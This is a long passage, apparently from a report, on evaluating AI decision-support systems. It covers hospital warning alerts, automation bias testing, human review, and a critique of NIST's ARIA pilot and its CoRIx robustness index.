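The best-known older evidence for hospital alerts is a 2022 study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) includes this study, in which Adams and colleagues monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

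The hospitals did not assign prompt confirmation at random. A ward that confirms alerts quickly may be better staffed and treat every patient sooner, which would exaggerate the benefit. Clinicians may also respond fastest to the sickest patients, which would make the benefit look smaller. The TREWS results are therefore encouraging about prompt responses, but do not establish that the alert caused the lower death rate.

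Randomised trials have since found fewer deaths with two other warning systems. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested a system that reads heart tracings and warns doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% of the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the control group.

The second system, CONCERN, is closer to the ward alert. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that CONCERN calculates hourly risk scores from signs of nurses' concern, such as how often they assess a patient. In a cluster randomised trial whose results appeared in April 2025, the risk of death was about 36% lower with CONCERN, but the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was about 25% higher.

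The extra transfers may be part of how the system saved lives. The invented hospital counts both emergency transfers and deaths as deteriorations, so it could mistake a rise in transfers and a fall in deaths for harm. It should report deaths and transfers separately.

Studies without randomisation are harder to interpret. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* reports that deaths among high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced Epic's deterioration alert. That is a 24% fall in the odds of death, but adjusting for patients' risk reduced it to 18%. Differences in patients' risk therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent improvement, and unmeasured factors could account for more.

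Hospitals in Korea introduced a cardiac arrest warning on general wards at different times. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports that 6.7% of sepsis patients died with the system and 9.8% without it. Yet intensive treatment and stronger antibiotics did not start significantly sooner, which is puzzling if the warning saves lives by speeding up treatment. The study may have been too small to detect faster treatment, or something else may have improved. A randomised stepped-wedge trial of a similar system may help settle this, but by October 2026 Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had published only its protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*.

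How a hospital presents the advice may matter as much as the model. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* finds a clear difference between systems that are part of the daily workflow and systems that only display an alert. In one American study, reminders based on a model's predictions raised the share of seriously ill patients with a documented conversation about their wishes from 3.4% to 13.5%. This large change in process may be valuable in itself, but it isn't evidence that patients lived longer.

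Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, argues that emergency departments should judge sepsis alerts by whether they change care safely, and not by the area under the ROC curve. He cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts. The main results from live use are:

| Study | Process | Accuracy or judged errors | Patient outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
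| MASAI (Gommers and colleagues) | 44% fewer readings | Sensitivity up from 73.8% to 80.5% | No significant change in interval cancers |
| Penda, 2025 (Korom and colleagues) | Visits 3.4 minutes longer | 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant change |
| Penda, 2026 (Agweyu and colleagues) | Fuller notes | Better diagnoses and plans in the notes | No significant change |
| Nigeria (Abaluck and colleagues) | 54% of prescriptions changed | Better on paper, little or no gain for on-site physicians | Not tested |
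| Heart tracing alert | Warnings to doctors | Not the main outcome | Deaths down from 4.3% to 3.6% |

Patient outcomes improved most clearly where the system warned about a serious, fairly common event that staff could act on. In primary care, most patients recover whatever the officer does, so even better decisions can improve outcomes only slightly overall.

### Do people and AI do better together?

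Controlled experiments can compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same cases. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 such experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That shortfall was small but statistically significant, at 0.23 standard deviations.

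The nurse in the first example shows the same pattern, with a score of 820, between 750 and 850. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at noticing when the advice is wrong. Combinations also did worse on tasks that required a decision than on those that involved creating something, such as a text.

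The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most used much weaker AI than today's. A later trial with GPT-4 found an even wider gap. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% for those with only their usual resources, even though GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the physicians without it.

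That result shows that giving people a strong model isn't enough if they use it like a search engine or look for support for their first idea. It does not show that GPT-4 should have replaced the physicians, because someone had already examined the patients and selected the relevant facts for the written cases. The Nigerian experiment suggests that care often goes wrong at that stage.

Outside medicine, the US Air Force ran a series of military planning experiments called DASH in 2025. Software and human teams proposed *courses of action*, or ways to respond to a threat. Major General Robert Claude said in September that the software had produced ten plans in under ten seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. But the software's plans were not necessarily viable.

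Plan quality appears to have improved in a later experiment. The Air Force reported that 97% of the plans from the best software were viable, compared with 48% of the plans that people wrote in about 19 minutes. This somewhat favors the software, because it compares the best program with the human teams as a whole.

Neither result shows whether officers made better decisions. If a program offers ten plans in seconds and some of them would fail, an officer has to check all ten instead of three, probably under pressure to match the software's speed. A test of decision support would have to measure how often officers using the software chose a viable plan and how long they took to check the plans and choose one.

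### Do explanations protect people from wrong advice?

Designers often hope that users will notice bad advice if they can see an explanation for it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians. They diagnosed written cases of patients with breathing failure, sometimes with predictions from an ordinary model and sometimes from a deliberately biased one. The explanations were images highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

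| | Change in accuracy from the clinicians' 73% baseline |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased model harmed clinicians' decisions far more than the ordinary model helped them. Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, which could be due to chance. The recovery was this small even though the images could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as bones, which gave attentive clinicians a reason to doubt the prediction.

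*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two kinds of AI explanation in an experiment with 220 physicians. One marked the relevant area of the X-ray, and the other showed similar images from earlier cases. The marked areas made the advice more persuasive but didn't make its mistakes easier to spot. When the AI was right, physicians were right about 93% of the time with marked areas and 85% with similar images. When it was wrong, they were right only about 24% and 26% of the time, respectively.

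Both experiments used images, so other kinds of explanation may still work. A statement such as "no laboratory results since yesterday" gives the nurse a fact to check against the record, whereas a coloured patch on an X-ray mostly shows where to look. But a supplier that claims its explanations prevent over-reliance should test them on cases where the system is wrong.

### Testing for automation bias

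Testers can measure automation bias by planting known errors. Suppose 60 nurses each assess 40 simulated patients, and the software's score is wrong for eight of them. Each nurse sees the score for half of the patients, and the testers arrange the sets so that each patient appears equally often with and without it. The results might be:

| | Nurses right without the score | Nurses right with the score | Change |
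| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score is right (32 patients) | 75% | 87% | +12 points |
| Score is wrong (8 patients) | 70% | 45% | −25 points |

The 25-point fall measures automation bias. A test with only wrong scores would make a nurse who ignored the software look perfect, so the test also includes correct scores to measure the benefit that nurse would miss.

The hospital can also estimate the effect in use. If the software is right for 85% of patients, the expected change is 0.85 × 12 − 0.15 × 25, a gain of about 6 points. The advice helps overall if the software is right more than about 68% of the time. If it performs much worse on a surgical ward, the same nurses could decide better there without it.

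Under Article 14, the EU's AI Act requires only that the people who oversee a high-risk system can remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. A nurse could explain the bias correctly in a quiz and still follow a wrong score on a night shift. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to set clear standards for judging whether overseers recognise the bias or whether their oversight is effective.

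The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Other clauses cover the time people have to react, overload and conflict, training material, and the functions that let someone disregard, override or reverse an output. The two clauses on automation bias together take up less than a page, so they are unlikely to specify how many errors to plant, how many users to test or how large a fall in accuracy is acceptable.

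The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and is not specific to any sector. Suppliers are well placed to plant errors because they control the software. But a 25-point fall among rested nurses in a supplier's test room may be larger on a ward where each nurse has twice as many patients. A hospital would do well to ask the supplier for its test materials and repeat the test with its own staff.

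### Rare errors and lost skills

Like other simulations, a test with planted errors tends to overstate how vigilant people are on the ward. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a nurse handles 50 cases per shift, the nurse will see one error every 20 shifts on average. By then, the nurse has seen hundreds of correct answers and come to regard checking as a waste of time.

Airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage, then display a message that the weapon was artificial. This helps keep screeners alert and lets airports measure how many weapons they catch. A hospital could similarly add invented patients to the list of alerts that a nurse reviews at a desk, but it must ensure that nobody treats an invented patient or delays a visit to a real one.

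*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), also questions common assumptions about human oversight, including that automated systems will hand unusual cases over to a person and that automation does not influence human judgement. If both assumptions fail in the same case, the person gets no warning that the case is unusual and sees a confident wrong answer on the screen.

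People who use the system may also become worse at doing the task without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workloads may have contributed to the drop. If the loss of skill is real, it matters most when the system fails and doctors have to work alone.

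The Penda officers may have experienced the opposite. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers learned to avoid common mistakes. But these figures come from the same tool that gave the officers feedback, so they may partly have learned to write notes that don't trigger a red response.

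The timing of the advice could explain the results. AI Consult commented after an officer had written something down, so the officer had to think first. The colonoscopy software pointed to growths while the doctor was still looking. A hospital could find out which effect its own system has by withholding the advice in a random sample of simulated cases every few months and tracking how well staff do alone. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments of this kind, in which people see the algorithm's advice repeatedly and its effect on them may change.

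### When the system is better than its reviewer

Human review is a doubtful safeguard when the system is much more accurate than the reviewer. Suppose a system is right in 99% of 10,000 yes-or-no cases, a reviewer is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. The reviewer would disagree with 90 of the system's 100 errors, but also with 990 of its correct answers, so only about 8% of the reviewer's objections would be right.

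If the reviewer's answer always overrides the system's, accuracy falls from 99% to 90%. Having a second, equally accurate reviewer settle the 1,080 disagreements raises it to 98.8%, still slightly below the system alone. A reviewer who approves everything leaves accuracy at 99%.

Review can still help when the reviewer knows something the system doesn't, such as that a sensor has come loose or that the patient looks grey. It can also help when some errors do more harm than others. If a missed deterioration is far worse than an unnecessary visit, the hospital can let the nurse add visits but not cancel them. With the figures above, if 500 of the 10,000 patients need a visit, the system misses five. A nurse who can only add visits would catch four or five of them, but would also add about 940 unnecessary visits. Deciding whether that is worthwhile involves the same trade-off as setting the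 alert threshold.

In the third situation, the system's confidence scores show which of its answers are doubtful. If half of its 100 errors are among the 200 answers with the lowest confidence, a person can review those 200 carefully instead of spending a few seconds on each of 10,000. The benefit depends on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and reviewing only those 200 would leave the other 50 errors unchecked.

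In all three situations, the reviewer needs to form an independent opinion. One way to support this is to record the reviewer's own answer before showing the system's, as the Nigerian experiment did. The draft European standard has separate clauses on the independence and competence of people who manually check matches from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For most other systems, recording a first answer for every case would take too much time, but a hospital could do it for a random sample. It would then know how often its staff overrule the system and how often they are right to. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful and fewer than half of the overrides are right, the review is making decisions worse.

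## Can robustness in real use be reduced to a score?

A field test of a decision support system produces many results. For the hospital alert, these could include how fast nurses respond, how often they follow wrong scores and how many patients deteriorate. A committee choosing between two alerts would find a single figure easier to use. NIST tried to calculate one in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme.

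### Three everyday tasks

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report on the programme's pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. These were chatbots built on language models, and each took on at least one of three tasks. The tasks were harmless, but each stood in for a more serious risk:

| Task | What the chatbot should do | Risk it stands for |
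| --- | --- | --- |
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest meals that suit the user's diet and preferences | Harm from personalisation, such as bias |
| Pathfinder | Help to plan a trip | Confident false statements |

NIST (2025) tested the chatbots at three levels. In *model testing*, each chatbot received a fixed set of three prompts about television, eight about meals or five about travel. In *red teaming*, testers tried to make the chatbot break its rules, either by releasing prohibited information or by withholding permitted information. For example, a television chatbot would fail if it refused to name an actor's other shows. In *field testing*, ordinary users chose their own series, meal or trip and talked to the chatbot until they felt they had what they needed.

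Seven annotators then answered questions about 508 dialogues, such as whether the chatbot had broken a rule or given out-of-date information. In a questionnaire, the field testers rated the information on seven-point scales, for example from "unhelpful" to "helpful", and said whether they trusted the chatbot and whether it had revealed spoilers or ignored their diet. The red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked.

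The pilot is more informative about this method than about professional decision support. Its users performed staged tasks without the professional duty a nurse has. In the questionnaire, they reported how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, so the results don't show what they ate or whether it made them ill.

### How the index works

NIST combines the annotators' and testers' answers in the *Contextual Robustness Index*, or CoRIx. The index builds on the TS 5723 definition of robustness, but specifies that the "variety of circumstances" includes real-world contexts and users' expectations in them. Every answer becomes a number from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk. NIST's slides, *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, show a plan to cover all seven characteristics of trustworthiness in the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, but the pilot covers only "valid and reliable".

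The index is an example of a *measurement tree*, which Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) define mathematically in *Branching Out*. The leaves of the tree are the individual answers. Each point above them summarises the points directly below it with a rule the designer chooses, such as a mean, median or maximum. A reader can start at the total and work down to see where it came from.

In the pilot, the rules were:

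1. Average the answers to each question.
2. Average the questions, separately for annotators and for testers.
3. Average the annotators' and testers' scores at each testing level.
4. Take the highest of the three levels as the total.

For field testers' ratings, the first two steps use medians.

The published scores for the meal planner fit these rules. On the fixed prompts, annotators gave it 9.00 for not working as claimed, 7.00 for not addressing the request, 5.33 for breaking rules, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for likely user dissatisfaction. The mean is 6.30, which is also the score for the level because there were no users at this level.

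| Testing level | Annotators | Testers | Score for the level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prompts | 6.30 | – | 6.30 |
| Adversarial testers | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |
| **Total (the maximum)** | | | **6.30** |

The total comes entirely from the eight fixed prompts, which all ask how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July or follow up on such a request. The field result affects the total only if it goes above 6.30.

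### What the total can hide

Suppose the meal planner had done much worse in its field test, and both annotators and users had given it a 10 for ignoring people's dietary restrictions. The annotators' average would rise only from 3.56 to 4.64, because this is one of seven questions. The users' score would stay at 2.03, because it is the median of five numbers, and raising a number already above the median doesn't change it. The field score would rise from 2.80 to 3.33, but the total would still be 6.30, so a meal planner that suggested peanuts to every user with a nut allergy would get the same total as the real one.

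Conversely, a developer could train the meal planner to give perfect answers to the eight prompts, which NIST has now published. If that brought its score on them to zero, the total would drop from 6.30 to 3.39, even if the chatbot answered everyone else as before.

For the television chatbot, the total of 4.29 comes from the field test, but this depends on using the median of the users' scores. Their scores for the five questions were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00, so the median is 5.00 and the mean is 3.33. With the mean, the field score would be 3.46, and the total would be the red-teaming score of 3.55 instead. The 0.00 was for the question about whether the chatbot revealed spoilers, the one thing it was supposed to avoid, and the median would still be 5.00 if that score had been 10.

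There is a good argument for using the highest testing-level score as the total. If the total is below 4, every level's score is below 4, so good results at one level can't hide bad results at another. But the scores within levels are averaged, so a bad result there can still be hidden. The travel planner's total was only 2.88, although one of its field scores, for giving low-value information, was 7.41.

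The maximum also tends to exaggerate risk when the scores are uncertain, because the highest score is likely to include an upward error. If the true risk at each of three levels were 3 and each measured score had a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the maximum would average about 3.8. Adding a fourth testing level of the same kind would raise that average further, even though the chatbot would be no worse.

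Another problem is that the total measures the risk in the worst of three situations, while robustness concerns how much performance changes between them. A chatbot that scores 6 in all three is consistently poor, but it gets the same total of 6 as one that scores 1, 1 and 6, which performs well in the first two situations.

Subtracting one level's score from another wouldn't solve this, because the levels use different questions. Annotators judged whether dialogues contained low-value information only for red teaming and field testing, for example. Five questions for annotators appear at all three levels, and averaging just those gives a fairer comparison:

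| Mean of the five shared questions | Fixed prompts | Adversarial testers | Ordinary users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| Television chatbot | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

The travel planner and the television chatbot did worse with people than with fixed prompts, as one would expect of systems that work better in the laboratory than in the field. The meal planner did much better with people. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the meal planner may cope badly with single automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble real use.

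The wording of the prompts makes the second and third reasons plausible. Several begin with phrases like "Actually, this is what I meant", and one asks whether the recipe shouldn't include cheese. These make sense only as part of a conversation. The prompts also include unusual traps, such as a request for meat "the more raw, the better". This makes 6.30 a poor summary of how the meal planner performed for its users, though it doesn't show that the planner was safe.

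### The people behind the numbers

The three published totals are based on 196 annotated sessions, with ratings from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the meal planner's high scores on the fixed prompts come from small samples and pass directly up the tree to the total.

The whole pilot also had few annotators. Four people assessed risks and rule-breaking, and two handled each of the other four groups of questions. If one of two annotators is stricter than the other, a chatbot's score depends on which of them judged its dialogues. A measure of agreement such as kappa can show how serious this is, but only if both annotators judge some of the same dialogues.

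Some groups of questions also had few answers. Annotators recorded 964 judgements about risk but only 65 about the content of the replies, a group that includes the question on low-value information. On that question, the three chatbots scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in the field test, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. Agreement to within a hundredth of a point looks more like a product of the measurement, although three different chatbots on three different tasks may all have padded their answers. The question doesn't distinguish between the chatbots but has a large effect on their scores. Without it, the annotators' field score for the meal planner would fall from 3.56 to 2.92.

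NIST reports judgements on rule-breaking in two tables, "non-calibrated" and "calibrated". Annotators usually calibrate by comparing their answers and agreeing on how to apply a question.

| Did the chatbot break a rule? | Non-calibrated | Calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| Question did not arise | 223 | – |
| **Share of "yes" among clear answers** | **29%** | **18%** |

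The rate of rule-breaking is about a third lower in the calibrated judgements. Calibration may not fully explain this, since the two sets of judgements may cover different mixes of dialogues. But if it explains even half of the gap, the way annotators prepare could matter as much as a real difference between two chatbots. Before calibration, annotators who reached the question couldn't decide in 15% of cases, even though the rules were fairly concrete, such as not revealing a plot. It would be harder to judge whether a nurse's response to an alert was "appropriate".

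Users and annotators also disagreed:

| Field test | Annotators' score | Users' score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planner | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| Television chatbot | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planner | 3.56 | 2.03 |

Users saw less risk than annotators in two of the three chatbots and more in the third. Part of the gap exists because the two groups answered different questions, but it remains where the questions are similar. Users of the television chatbot gave it 0.00 for revealing spoilers, while annotators gave the same field test 3.26 for breaking rules. Both scores could be right, because an annotator may count a plot detail that the user didn't mind, or a refusal to give permitted information, which the users' question doesn't cover. A user who hasn't seen the series may also fail to recognise a spoiler.

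It is better to report the two scores side by side than to average them, because an average hides disagreements that developers would want to investigate. If nurses like an alert that expert reviewers find misleading, the average would make it look mediocre when it is popular and dangerous. This is a realistic worry, since health workers in the Nigerian experiment liked advice that barely improved their plans.

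Outsiders can't easily check the annotators' work. Greenberg and colleagues released their code with example data to protect participants, so others can repeat the calculations but not the judgements behind them. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* describes a plan to release anonymised dialogues after each series of evaluations. Independent annotators could re-score these dialogues to find out how much the scores depend on who assigns them.

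### Why the scores can't rank anything

NIST warns that comparing the three published totals is meaningless because each comes from a different application and task. Greenberg and colleagues chose this arrangement to stop readers from ranking models on results that don't yet account for uncertainty. A television chatbot's score of 4.29 doesn't mean it is safer than a meal planner with a score of 6.30.

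Even if two systems do the same task, a tree may not show which is better. Greenberg and colleagues define an ordering for trees with the same structure and summary rules:

tree 1 ≤ tree 2 if and only if, at every point, the value in tree 1 ≤ the value in tree 2

This is a *partial* ordering, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose a hospital tests two alerts in the same way and gives each a risk score from 0 to 10 at three levels. Alert A scores 2 on stored records, 6 with simulated sensor faults and 3 on the ward, while Alert B scores 4 at every level. Neither is better throughout, so the ordering doesn't rank them. A single total does, but the winner depends on the rule:

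| Rule for the total | Alert A | Alert B | Lower risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 3.7 | 4.0 | A |
| Average, with the ward test counted twice | 3.5 | 4.0 | A |
| Average, with sensor faults counted twice | 4.3 | 4.0 | B |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 4.0 | B |

The tests can't show which rule is right. A hospital with old sensors has reason to prefer Alert B, while one with new sensors and a busy ward may prefer Alert A. A supplier that chooses the rule after seeing the results can usually find one that favours its product.

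NIST plans to explore weighting the questions, so that a suggestion that triggers an allergy could count for more than a padded answer. The pilot's plain averages don't allow this. The agency also wants to design the questions and the tree together. In the pilot, it chose which questions would count towards validity only after testing ended. Fixing the weights and the choice of questions in advance would make it harder for anyone to favour a result.

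The other main plan is to measure uncertainty and carry it up the tree. Greenberg and colleagues are considering *bootstrapping*, among other methods. A program would draw 19 field testers at random from the original 19, allowing repeats, and recalculate the whole tree. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the totals would form an interval. For the meal planner, this interval would be misleadingly narrow, because the total hardly ever depends on the field testers. The program would also have to redraw the prompts and annotators. With eight prompts and a few annotators, the interval would probably be very wide.

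NIST doesn't present the index as a pass mark, and its *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for certification or oversight. NIST division chief Mark Przybocki says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number "is often insufficient" to describe how well a complex system performs. But if a report prints a total above the tree, a busy reader will probably remember the total.

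### Building a test around a purpose

Since the pilot, NIST has focused more on helping organisations design their own tests and less on a shared index. On 18 September 2026 it published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components an organisation needs for an ARIA-style evaluation of an application.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a broader draft released six weeks earlier, invited comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation puts its system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what it wants to measure. The draft includes an example assessment built this way.

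The framework has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names. A hospital might apply them to the ward alert like this:

| Stage | What the hospital might do |
| --- | --- |
| Articulate and organize | State the aim: nurses should reach deteriorating patients sooner at night, without dropping their routine rounds |
| Define and construct | Choose what to measure, such as the time from alert to bedside visit, and design a silent trial and a simulated night shift |
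| Apply and measure | Run both, with temporary staff among the nurses |
| Synthesize and interrogate | Decide what the results support, and list what nobody tested |

The first stage would have helped with the meal planner. If the aim had been to protect users with allergies, the designers would have had reason to give that question more weight than politeness or padding, and to recruit testers with allergies.

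Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes the lack of a standard list of tests because organisations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without having assessed the right risk. He reports that the draft discusses *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. Marks wants compliance staff to ask what an evaluation was meant to find out, why it used those measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what it left out.

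These questions are useful to a hospital that receives a supplier's test report, but they require someone who can judge the answers. A supplier that sets its own aims can also easily choose convenient ones. It could state an aim of high accuracy on stored records and carry out all four stages conscientiously without ever showing the alert to a nurse.

NIST is also preparing a proposal for an international standard on testing. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline, separates the four words in "TEVV", which people often use interchangeably:

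- *Evaluation* is the general term for determining how far something meets stated criteria.
- *Verification* is evaluation against a specification. For the alert, it could check that the software calculates the score the designers intended.
- *Validation* is evaluation against the needs of a particular use. It could check that the alert helps nurses on this hospital's wards.
- *Testing* is one method of evaluation, which follows a strictly specified and repeatable procedure.

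By these definitions, a supplier that doesn't know which hospital will buy an alert can verify it but can't fully validate it. The outline also describes a trade-off that explains much of the difficulty with CoRIx. Narrowing a concept makes measurements more consistent but leaves out part of what the evaluator wanted to know. For example, whether a nurse opened the alert within five minutes has a clear answer, but two reviewers may disagree about whether the nurse used it well, which is closer to what the hospital cares about.

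The proposed standard would provide a general framework, with methods in an appendix. It wouldn't set detailed rules for testing a ward alert, because NIST considers the methods too unsettled. In July 2026 NIST still listed the standard as an outline, although a companion document on AI documentation had reached a full public draft. After further drafts, the proposal has to go through the American committee that feeds into ISO/IEC's SC 42, where NIST expects no more influence than any other contributor.

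### A common test or a tailored one?

If each supplier designs its own tailored test, a buyer can't compare two alerts, which is also a drawback of general definitions of robustness. A common test also saves effort for small hospitals, which may have nobody who can design an evaluation.

NIST supports this approach too. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on the same data with the same measures. According to NIST, developers will learn how their models compare with others. The agency keeps the test data in an environment developers can't reach, so models can't be trained on the answers, as they now could be with the eight hamburger prompts.

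A shared test may not resemble the buyer's situation. The second version of Epic's sepsis model ranked patients much better at some American health systems than at others, so a score from one shared set of records would have misled at least some of them. If every supplier competes on the same score, they may also improve the score without improving robustness in real use, an example of Goodhart's law.

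Przybocki wants both general and context-specific evaluation, and expects future versions of ARIA to let agencies or industries adapt the scores to the risks they can tolerate. Adapted scores would suit each agency better, but two agencies that weight the component scores differently could give the same chatbot different totals. They could still compare results if they published the component scores, which is the best argument for using a tree of scores instead of a single number.

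It seems most practical to use a common test for the software and a tailored test for its use. Field standards like those that Tamponi and colleagues propose could set the common test, preferably with hidden records. A hospital would then test the best candidates with its own nurses. It could set a limit for each result that matters, such as the number of missed patients and the number of false alerts per shift, and reject any candidate that exceeds one, so it wouldn't need a total score. Good response times then couldn't make up for missed patients, and the committee would have to decide openly how many misses it will accept.

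Tailored field tests can still share definitions. If hospitals agree on what counts as an alert, a response and a missed patient, each can choose its own scenarios and staff, and others can interpret the results. Hospitals with similar wards could also pool their figures. Few hospitals alone have enough wards to detect a modest effect on patients, so pooled results from comparable tests would be more useful to them than a robustness score.
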